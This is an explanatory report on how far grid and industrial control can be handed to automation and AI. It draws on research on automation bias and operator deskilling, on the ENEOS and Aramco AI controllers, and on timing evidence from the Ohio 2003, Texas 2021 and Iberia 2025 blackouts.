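After a blackout, regulators and customers want to know who decided what and why, and nobody can dismiss or cross-examine a computer. Marot and Rozier's group want any AI assistant to keep it clear who is in charge and to help operators understand enough to explain their decisions.

A company can be accountable for a machine without having an employee approve each action, as grid companies are for relays and lift manufacturers are for automatic doors. Adding an operator may even make accountability worse if the operator has only formal control, because the company can then blame someone who could not have prevented the accident.

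Defenders of human control can reply that a company is easier to hold to account when particular people had real control over particular decisions. With a relay, the engineer who chose the setting had that control. With a system that keeps learning or devises its own plans, it may be hard to find anyone who had comparable control over the decision.

This premise also rests partly on current law, under which people and organisations are liable and, in some industries, a qualified person is expected to be at the controls. Laws can change, and the legal need for people may end once legislators settle who pays when an automatic system fails. The moral claim depends less on the law, because customers who lose power are owed a reason whatever the liability rules are. But a company could give that reason if it understands its own system.

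### Proving that the system is safe

Engineers can test a relay against a list of faults, but a learned controller responds to too many combinations of conditions to list. When it goes wrong, there may be no usable explanation, and RAND warns that people might then be unable to understand a harmful decision or fix its cause. Each new system also gives attackers another target.

Nobody can verify a human operator either, but companies trust operators with the grid after training them, examining them and watching them work. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion in damage. The attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is ten thousand times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Human control would not necessarily prevent this, because operators see and control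 the grid through computers that an attacker could also reach.

The comparison with operators overlooks that a flaw in a widely used program is present in every control room that runs it, whereas one operator's misjudgement affects one shift. The small scale of past attacks is only partly reassuring, because GovAI found no single technical obstacle to attackers, and the main constraint appeared to be operational.

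One response is to limit what the unpredictable software does. GridMind, an assistant from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses language models to interpret a task and coordinate specialised programs. Trusted engineering tools supply all the numerical results and recommendations, and GridMind verifies them. This protects against invented numbers, but the tools can still run the wrong calculation if a language model misinterprets the task.

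Another response is to use new AI where mistakes do little harm. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes AI agents that run simulation tools for grid studies and help train new operators. A mistake in this work may mislead an engineer or a trainee, but it does not open a switch on the grid.

### Driverless metros

Metro companies have accepted fully automatic control, which grid companies refuse. The metro industry grades automation from 0, where a driver has no automatic protection, to 4, where trains run unattended and nobody on board has to drive or be ready to take over.

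According to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a count by the international public transport association, 60 urban areas had at least one such line at the end of 2023, up from 13 in 2000. The lines' total length had grown by 75 per cent in three years to 2,279 kilometres, or 11 per cent of the world's metro length.

The premise about rare situations is the first that doesn't hold for metros, because metro companies changed the surroundings to suit automated trains. UITP counts a system as a metro only if it runs on its own right-of-way, so trains meet no cars or cyclists. Converting an old line also requires new signalling, new or heavily modified trains, and barriers between the platforms and the tracks, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*.

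Errors are also easier to contain on driverless metros, since a train that detects a problem can stop, and a stopped train is usually safe. Braking does not require weighing one person's interests against another's. The metro company is still accountable for accidents even though the train has no driver.

People still work elsewhere in automated metro systems. Community of Metros' *Research* describes a study of how metros prepare for automated operation, which covers staffing and emergency management as well as platform doors. A train stopped in a smoke-filled tunnel isn't safe, and passengers may need someone to lead them out.

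Automatic train control is hard to verify even on a closed track, as a crash on Washington's Red Line showed. In June 2009 a train under automatic control hit a stationary train that the track equipment had failed to detect, killing nine people. The system's owner did not know about the flaw, and the driver on board applied the emergency brake too late to prevent the crash. OECD's *Washington Metro Approves Full Automation of Red Line Trains Amid Safety Concerns* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that the transit authority's board has now approved a $913 million plan to run the line without drivers, despite concerns about safety and jobs.

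### The controller at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. One of the plant's distillation columns separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature disturbs the process. Ordinary automatic control could not handle these disturbances, so operators used to adjust two important valves by hand.

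The plant now leaves those valves to a controller from Yokogawa, an automation company. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the highest score under rules written by engineers. Yokogawa (2022) describes how the two companies introduced it. The program first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers compared its behaviour with past operating records and then gave it live data. At this stage, experienced operators judged its instructions and entered its valve settings themselves. After these checks, the program controlled the column directly for 35 days in January and February 2022. The existing safety interlocks and emergency shutdown devices stayed in place.

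Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of further use. The controller had kept working through changes in outdoor temperature of about 40°C and cut steam consumption by 40 per cent compared with manual control. Yokogawa calls this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. All of these results concern two valves and come from the seller and its customer, who both have reasons to present the project favourably.

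Even so, the case shows why it was less important here to prove in advance that the program would always be right. The controller works in a narrow range, keeping the liquid within 5 per cent of its target level. If it performs badly, the likely result is wasted steam or a batch of poor product, and separate safety equipment guards against anything worse. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal control. Together, these limits keep errors from spreading far or lasting long.

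ENEOS did not accept a fully automatic system in the strict sense, because its operators are on the loop and can stop the AI. During the 35-day test, the AI moved the valves in ways some operators had not thought of, so they telephoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop it.

Similar controllers have since run more than a single column. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent in electricity.

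### Grids, nuclear plants and ships

If a nuclear reactor's pressure, temperature or power passes a set limit, a protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for human approval. In many designs, automatic equipment can also handle the first half hour of a foreseeable accident. People still decide when to restart the reactor and raise its power, because a mistaken restart can endanger the public, whereas an unnecessary shutdown costs money. Shutdown also carries some risk, since the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for a long time afterwards.

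Autopilots steer ships, and many engine rooms run unattended at night, but officers still decide how to avoid other vessels. They usually have minutes to decide, but anyone can use the sea, including small boats that don't transmit their position, and the collision rules leave some decisions to good seamanship. Rare situations therefore matter more for ships than for metros, where platform doors can keep people off the track.

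| Process | Left to the machine | Kept by people | Is there a safe state to fall back on? | Premises that weigh most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Driving and braking | Evacuation, disruptions | Usually, by stopping | Verification |
| ENEOS column | Two valves | Supervision, the decision to stop the AI | Yes, normal control or shutdown | Verification, within narrow limits |
| Nuclear reactor | Emergency shutdown | Restart, raising power | Partly, since shut-down fuel still needs cooling | Errors that cannot be undone, verification, accountability |
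| Ship | Steering a course, routine engine control | Avoiding collisions | Sometimes, but not near rocks or in heavy traffic | Rare situations, accountability |
| Power grid | Disconnecting faults, frequency control, emergency load shedding | Redispatch, most switching, planned disconnection of customers | No, because stopping is a blackout | Spreading errors, people's interests |

A grid is the hardest case in the table because it has no safe way to stop. It is also spread over open country, and almost any large action affects people who had no part in the decision. These features explain why grid companies are more reluctant to automate than metro companies, but they don't justify refusing automation for every grid decision. A controller that adjusts the voltage at one substation within a narrow band, with separate protection and an easy return to manual control, is more like the ENEOS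 controller than like a machine that chooses which part of a city loses power.

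## What supervising a machine does to the supervisor

An easy return to manual control is of little use if the operator doesn't notice that it is needed or can no longer do the work by hand. The operator has to spot a rare fault in a system that may have worked well for months, and those months make the fault harder to spot. Yet people who argue for human oversight tend to assume that a person who can stop a machine will catch its errors.

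### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She used "irony" to mean a result that is the direct opposite of what people would expect. An engineer who considers operators unreliable automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the engineer does not know how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks. They must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

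Bainbridge called supervising a computer's decisions an "impossible task". A company automates certain decisions because a computer makes them faster than a person and takes more information into account. The operator therefore cannot verify the decisions as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company automated them because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

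Supervision is easier when an operator can check a result without repeating the calculation behind it. A grid operator can run a proposed switching plan through contingency analysis and see whether it leaves any line at risk of overload, which takes much less effort than finding the plan. But if the check uses the same measurements and network model as the planning software, an error in either will go unnoticed.

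### Attention

Bainbridge drew on experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could stay attentive for no more than about half an hour when little happened on the display they were watching. A control room shift lasts many times that. Asking operators to log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers down without taking them in. Companies therefore rely on automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working.

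Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. A controller compensates for a developing problem, so the measurements look normal until the controller reaches its limit, and then they suddenly get worse. An operator controlling the process by hand would have noticed that it needed larger and larger corrections.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, leads to errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice. Even diligent operators can make these errors, because someone who has checked several hundred recommendations and found them all correct has good reason to spend the time on something else.

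Evidence from driving suggests that supervising automation does not always reduce attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies that disagree about whether supervising partial automation gives drivers an unsuitable workload or much the same workload as manual driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews driving studies in which awareness got worse when drivers took up other tasks. Control room operators have many other tasks, including telephone calls and planned outages, so automation that frees their attention may just shift it to those tasks.

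### Awareness

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. According to Bainbridge, operators who control a process by hand keep conclusions and predictions about it in their heads, which take time to build up. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

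An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation gets no such preparation. If they needed 15 minutes to understand the state of the grid, they would use up all the time PJM allows for relieving a line above its emergency rating.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field. When the program failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving an answer.

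In Endsley's account, an operator taking over from automation must first detect that the system has failed and then work out what state it is in, including the state of the automation itself. One of her examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is much less steep. If so, the automation was working correctly, but the pilots were wrong about which instruction it was following.

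### Skill

An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that the finer parts of this skill, the size and timing of each correction, deteriorate without use. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the process like a beginner. When the process then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was clumsy. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

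The same applies to diagnosis and planning. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Grid control rooms could face this problem too. Many of TenneT's operators used to work in substations, and its operators still devise most remedies themselves. If software takes over more of that work, new operators will have fewer chances to learn it.

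Operators may themselves notice that they are losing skill. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She linked this to the importance of skill to people's status and to their knowing that they could take over if necessary. Without that knowledge, she thought, the job was one of the worst kinds, very boring but with a lot of responsibility.

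### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers stopped protecting the plane against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

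The aircraft was flying level and needed only small adjustments, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew did not recognise the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for most of a minute. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

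The pilots knew at once that the autopilot had stopped, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The warning system made matters worse because it stopped when the measured speed became extremely low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so the handover was possible, but the airline could not count on every crew to manage it.

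### What happens when automation fails in experiments

One accident cannot show how common such failures are. Onnasch and colleagues, who found that automation helps with routine work, combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of a task or took on later stages, such as choosing an action.

For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result. A value of +1 means the result always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means it had no consistent direction.

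| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The most consistent result is that automation improves routine performance. The reduction in workload was borderline statistically significant, and in two experiments people felt their workload was higher with more automation. Situation awareness declined in five experiments, stayed the same in four and improved in two.

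The losses were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the actions themselves keep the awareness they need to take over. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 correlation is poorly supported.

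Onnasch and colleagues found no level below which automation was free of risk, although some designers had hoped that a medium level would give most of the benefit without the loss. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people keep at least part of the job of choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern.

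It is uncertain how far these results apply to a control room. The correlations show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. The experiments could overstate the effect, because real operators know their system far better than students know a laboratory task. They could also understate it, because they mostly measure lost awareness and are too short to reproduce deskilling, the loss of skills over years of disuse.

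*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) groups the loss of awareness and the loss of skill together as "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity". The two are worth separating because a good briefing might restore an operator's awareness in minutes, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

### Are a person and an AI better together?

Oversight could still be worthwhile if a person improved on the machine's decisions while it was working normally. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan, his business school, that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

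The losses came in tasks where people had to make decisions, and gains were significantly greater in tasks that involved creating content. Combining people and AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to hurt when the AI was better.

A person who is less accurate than the AI can improve its decisions only by knowing when to disagree. As the AI gets better, it makes fewer errors for the person to correct, but a person whose habits haven't changed overrides about as many good decisions as before.

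These experiments do not settle the case for oversight, because they compare the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone. A combination can do better than an unaided operator and still do worse than the AI alone. A grid company can also learn little from average performance about the rare errors that cause great damage, which are the main reason for having somebody check.

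### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose, as an invented example, that a grid company's decision-support tool makes one wrong recommendation in every 500, and that the operator catches half of these errors but wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the correct advice. In every 1,000 recommendations, the operator would on average catch one error and reject about 20 good actions.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more an error costs than a lost good action. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the chance that the operator catches a wrong one and *f* the share of correct ones that the operator overrides. *L* is the loss avoided by catching an error, and *d* is the loss from rejecting a good action. The check pays if

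*p* · *c* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *d*,

or, rearranged,

*L* / *d* > (1 − *p*) · *f* / (*p* · *c*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.998 × 0.02 / (0.002 × 0.5), or about 20, so the check is worthwhile only if an error costs at least about 20 times as much as rejecting a good action. If rejecting a good plan adds €2,000 in redispatch costs, catching an error must save more than about €40,000. If each check also takes €10 of the operator's time, the threshold rises to about €50,000.

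| Invented case | How many times costlier an error must be |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 20 |
| Operator overrides only 0.2% of correct advice | 2 |
| Operator catches only one error in ten | 100 |
| Software makes one error in 5,000 recommendations | 200 |
| One error in 5,000, and the operator catches one in ten | 1,000 |

The last row shows Bainbridge's argument in numbers. Better software raises the threshold by making each check less valuable. If long reliable service also makes the operator less attentive, the threshold rises further.

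Even so, a check can easily pay for itself when an error is severe enough. If the wrong recommendation would cause €5 million of damage, catching half of such errors saves an average of €2.5 million per batch, while the check costs about €25,000 in lost good actions and operators' time. The same check would probably lose money on a routine adjustment that someone can reverse a minute later.

This favours checking fewer recommendations more carefully. Suppose the software could identify the 50 recommendations with the greatest potential for damage, and the wrong one was among them. The operator would then reject only about one good action per batch, and the threshold would fall from 20 to about 2. But the software would have to recognise which of its actions are dangerous, and a faulty model could get that wrong too.

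The formula leaves out three complications. A more suspicious operator usually catches more errors but also rejects more good advice, so a company cannot set *c* and *f* separately. Operators may catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones that do the most harm. And rejecting a good remedy for an overloaded line could be very expensive if the operator has no better alternative.

### What control-room studies add

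To apply this calculation to a real control room, a grid company would need to know how many errors its operators catch and how much correct advice they reject. There is very little published evidence from grids. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) presents a way to test how operators use such advice, but its results come from one pilot participant.

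The test took place in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. A neural network called ACAT recommended remedies for simulated equipment failures, and the participant worked through seven scenarios on a standard test network, with and without the tool. Researchers measured heart rate, completion times and the quality of each solution, and used questionnaires to record workload and trust.

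The participant took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, although the differences were not statistically significant and some came from seeing a scenario for the second time. He reported that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and he avoided using the tool in many scenarios. ACAT identified locations by number, but operators know substations by name. It also recommended cutting off customers too often, and the participant solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. Bainbridge described an older experiment with a similar result, in which people performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

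The participant's own judgement also failed once. He found a complete solution in the practice copy of the network but made fewer changes in the simulated live system, confident that they would be enough. Those changes left some equipment outside its limits.

The study draws on one person's experience with an early prototype, so it cannot show how often operators in general make either kind of mistake. It is more useful as a warning that operators may ignore advice instead of following it blindly. Automation bias is the better-known danger, but a tool that operators don't use gives them no benefit to offset the risk.

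In a larger experiment, described in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed 92 people, mostly engineering students, as they dealt with three equipment failures at a simulated formaldehyde plant. One of the four groups had an AI system that suggested what to do. Several participants did not notice its suggestions immediately, and some skipped essential steps and failed to solve the problem.

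Many in this group relied on the ordinary on-screen procedures instead of the AI's suggestions, and some turned to the AI only in certain situations, mainly when time was short. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI. Operators who save a tool for emergencies will have little practice with it when they need it. These observations come from two-hour sessions with people who were mostly not operators, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it would.

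Working operators do not appear to lose alertness during ordinary shifts. *Multifactorial Measurement of Mental Strain for Developing Adaptive Assistance Systems* (Rey-Becerra, Hartwig and Wischniewski, 2025) reports questionnaire results from 20 dispatchers at a German energy supplier, nearly all of them from its electricity division. They rated their energy at 3.5 out of 5 before a shift and 3.4 after it, and reported moderate workload and little tension. Self-reports are a weak measure of attention, however, and no serious incident happened during the study. The dispatchers were also doing their usual work, and their alertness might decline if automation left them with little to do except watch.

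### Keeping operators able to take over

Bainbridge's most direct remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that is impractical, she recommended simulators. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a highly realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. To practise diagnosing faults that appear as changes over time, they need one that reproduces those changes. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need to practise general problem-solving methods.

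She argued for these remedies but did not measure their effects. Practice in the skills an operator will need ought to help, and the Air France 447 crew's lack of high-altitude training shows why it matters. But this does not establish how many hours of practice are enough or how long the benefit lasts. Barshi (2024) writes that airlines put tremendous effort into teaching pilots the states of their automation and the transitions between them, but that pilots still do not always supervise it successfully.

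Training can also backfire. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to training, procedures and design, each of which can worsen the problem it was meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed one such case, in which companies train operators to follow written instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves when the instructions do not fit.

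Another option is to let people experience the automation's failures during training. Onnasch and colleagues mention an earlier study in which this affected how people worked with an automated aid, but none of their 18 experiments included such training, so they could not tell whether it would reduce the losses after a breakdown. Producing extra failures in the live system would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge warned, operators would stop trusting it.

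Grid companies can combine these methods more easily than airlines can, because many overloads leave time for a person to think. Operators could regularly work out their own remedy before seeing the software's, which would keep them in some practice at choosing actions. Simulator sessions could include wrong recommendations at unannounced moments, both to give operators practice and to measure how many errors they catch and how much good advice they reject. However, people who know they are in a simulator may be more suspicious than they would be on a quiet night shift.

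Training cannot help when a failure leaves only seconds to act. For such cases, Bainbridge advised making the automatic response reliable, whatever the cost, and not building the process if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. With slightly more time, operators can use a few heavily practised actions to stabilise the process while they work out what has happened. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely need to intervene.

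## When a human decision comes too late: evidence from blackouts and automatic switching

An operator who is alert, well trained and free to act can still be too slow. Whether a person can make a given decision at all depends on a comparison of times:

*t*(detect) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(choose) + *t*(execute) < *t*(allowed)

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis means working out what it is. The operator then chooses a remedy. Execution lasts from the order until it takes effect on the grid. The time allowed runs from the first visible sign of trouble until the remedy would no longer work. If these four steps together take longer than the time allowed, requiring an operator's approval means the remedy will come too late.

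### Fifteen minutes or two seconds

Line B, the overloaded line in the earlier example, carried 1,200 MVA and had to be back below 1,150 MVA within 15 minutes. Suppose the operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to confirm that the overload is real and two to choose a remedy. That leaves nine minutes for the remedy to take effect. Opening a switch might take one minute, which is fast enough.

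Redispatch might take too long. Suppose the operator has to move 100 megawatts of production to reduce the load on the line by 50. If the telephone calls take three minutes and the power stations change their output by 10 megawatts a minute, execution takes 13 minutes and the whole response takes 19. The operator thought equally fast in both cases, but only one remedy could be carried out in time.

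If redispatch fails, the fallback is to cut off customers. The owner of the lines may take five minutes to start doing this, so an operator who is still waiting to see whether redispatch works has to give up on it before minute 10.

In a frequency collapse, the missing power and the energy stored in the generators' rotors determine the time allowed. At first, frequency falls at a rate of

*f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2 · *H* · *S*),

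where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the missing power and *S* is the combined rating of the generators in service. *H* is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the generators' full output. On a 50-hertz grid with *H* at 4 seconds and a shortfall of 20 per cent of *S*, frequency falls by 1.25 hertz per second. It passes 49 hertz, where automatic load shedding starts in continental Europe, after 0.8 seconds. After 2 seconds it reaches 47.5 hertz, below which power stations may disconnect.

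The formula leaves out reserves and the drop in demand as frequency falls, both of which slow the fall. But they would have to slow it thirtyfold to give an operator even one minute.

### Ohio, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. At about 14:14, alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and its operators did not know. According to BTW Media, which follows the official investigation, the grid was still within its limits shortly before 15:05. At 15:05:41, FirstEnergy lost its first 345-kilovolt line after the line touched a tree.

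Two more of these lines failed at 15:32 and 15:41, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The smaller 138-kilovolt lines then began to fail. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

The operators therefore had an hour between the first line failure and the point of no return, and they had information from outside. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, a chapter by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, mentions "many phone calls" alongside the three line failures. Some came from neighbouring companies that had noticed trouble on FirstEnergy's lines. No alarms matched what the callers reported, so the operators were slow to see how serious the situation was.

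The Task Force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Investigators found that an operator or an automatic relay would have had to cut about 1,500 megawatts before the Sammis-Star line was lost.

The hour was long enough for people to choose and carry out the cut, but detecting the problem took up nearly all of it. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American reliability organisation, goes further. It blames the people and organisations whose decisions, or failure to act, let the problems develop, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause.

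The case supports modest automation. A separate program could have warned the operators that their alarms had stopped, and relays that cut off customers when voltage drops could have acted without the control room. But an automatic relay also made things worse that afternoon when it responded to high current and low voltage on the Sammis-Star line as if there were a short circuit, and disconnected a line that had no fault.

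### Texas, 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold shut down power stations across Texas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint report by NERC and the US federal energy regulator, FERC, found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable for more than two days. That was nearly half the record winter demand of ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid.

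ERCOT's operators began ordering utilities to cut off customers at about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February. Power stations kept failing, and at about 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal value of 60. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protection equipment would have started to disconnect many of the remaining power stations. The operators ordered larger cuts, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

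The Texas operators made the most urgent decision of the night in time, although Texas is sometimes cited as a case of operators overwhelmed by an unfamiliar event. They could do so because they had watched generation disappear for hours and did not need to diagnose the problem in the last few minutes. They also had a standard remedy and only had to decide how much load to cut.

The operators were also the only defence in a narrow band of frequencies that the automatic defences did not cover. ERCOT's load-shedding relays were set to act at 59.3 hertz, and the frequency stopped falling just above that. If it had settled at 59.35 hertz, the relays would not have cut off any customers, but the grid would still have lost its power stations after nine minutes.

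The cuts still harmed many people. ERCOT eventually had 20,000 megawatts of demand cut off, which FERC calls the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and some of them died as a result. Some cuts also hit gas facilities that supplied power stations, which made the shortage worse. The operators could decide in time how much to cut, but they relied on lists of circuits drawn up earlier, which nobody could correct in the middle of the night.

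### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because voltage was too high, in the first blackout of this kind in Europe. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators (TSOs), set up a panel of 49 experts from TSOs, regulators and regional coordination centres to investigate.

The trouble began with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's report, describes two episodes, at 12:03 and 12:19. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines. This calmed the oscillations but raised voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power.

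Operators counter high voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, they connected and disconnected these by hand. They had switched some off during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and had to reconnect them afterwards. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, the reconnected reactors helped stabilise voltage until 12:32. At that point, about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

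Voltage then began to rise quickly:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points; large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
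| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Operators had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection and 79 before the two countries lost synchronism. ENTSO-E's briefing gives no figure for the "processing time" needed to switch a reactor by hand, but it was too long for operators to connect the remaining 42 per cent in time.

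Other manual measures were slower still.

| Measure | Who or what acted | How long it took | What the panel recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect shunt reactors | Operators, by hand | Too long for the last 79 seconds | Automatic activation |
| Start a gas- or coal-fired plant to help control voltage | Operators asked, the owner started it | About 90 minutes for the quickest | Enough reactive power reserves beforehand, visible in real time |
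| Reduce the flow to Portugal | The two TSOs, by agreement | Not before 12:45 | Closer coordination between TSOs |
| Change the reactive power of wind and solar plants | Automatic, in fixed proportion to output | Immediate, but it made voltage rise | Control that responds to voltage |

Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) gives the times for the plant and the flow to Portugal. The last row shows that an automatic response can be inadequate. Those plants responded instantly, but under Spanish rules they absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell, regardless of the voltage.

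The panel also found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied, pv magazine reports. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) says that control rooms typically rerun their automated security analysis every 5 or 10 minutes, or after an event. Operators who switch faster than that act without knowing the full effect of their last step. Operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, which EPRI thinks can impair awareness.

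It is less clear how firmly the panel wants reactors automated. According to Power Magazine's summary, TSOs should replace manual activation with automatic control. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a milder recommendation, that TSOs should analyse approaches in detail and consider a common European one where appropriate. The key recommendations listed in ENTSO-E's briefing do not name reactors, but they do include the control mode of generators and defence plans that can deal with fast voltage changes.

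It is also uncertain whether automatic reactors would have been enough. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish TSO, maintains that its reactors worked correctly but that static devices like these cannot replace generators that continuously adjust to voltage. Red Eléctrica (2026) later pointed to simulations in the final report, which it says other panel members ran, in which the blackout does not happen if certain conventional power stations absorb more reactive power. The company has an interest in blaming the generators. EPRI calls automatic reactor switching effective and says that Spain makes little use of it, but it did its review for Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations. The two sides disagree about whose equipment should have responded, but neither suggests that faster operators would have solved the problem.

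Automatic load shedding, which responds to falling frequency, operated as designed in both countries but did not help. When the problem is high voltage, cutting off customers can raise the voltage further because it reduces the load on the lines.

The record of the event is incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault recordings and that many clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to establish the exact order of events. This makes it hard to say why particular plants disconnected. It hardly affects the conclusion about operators, who would still have had too little time to act if the 79-second figure were wrong by a few seconds.

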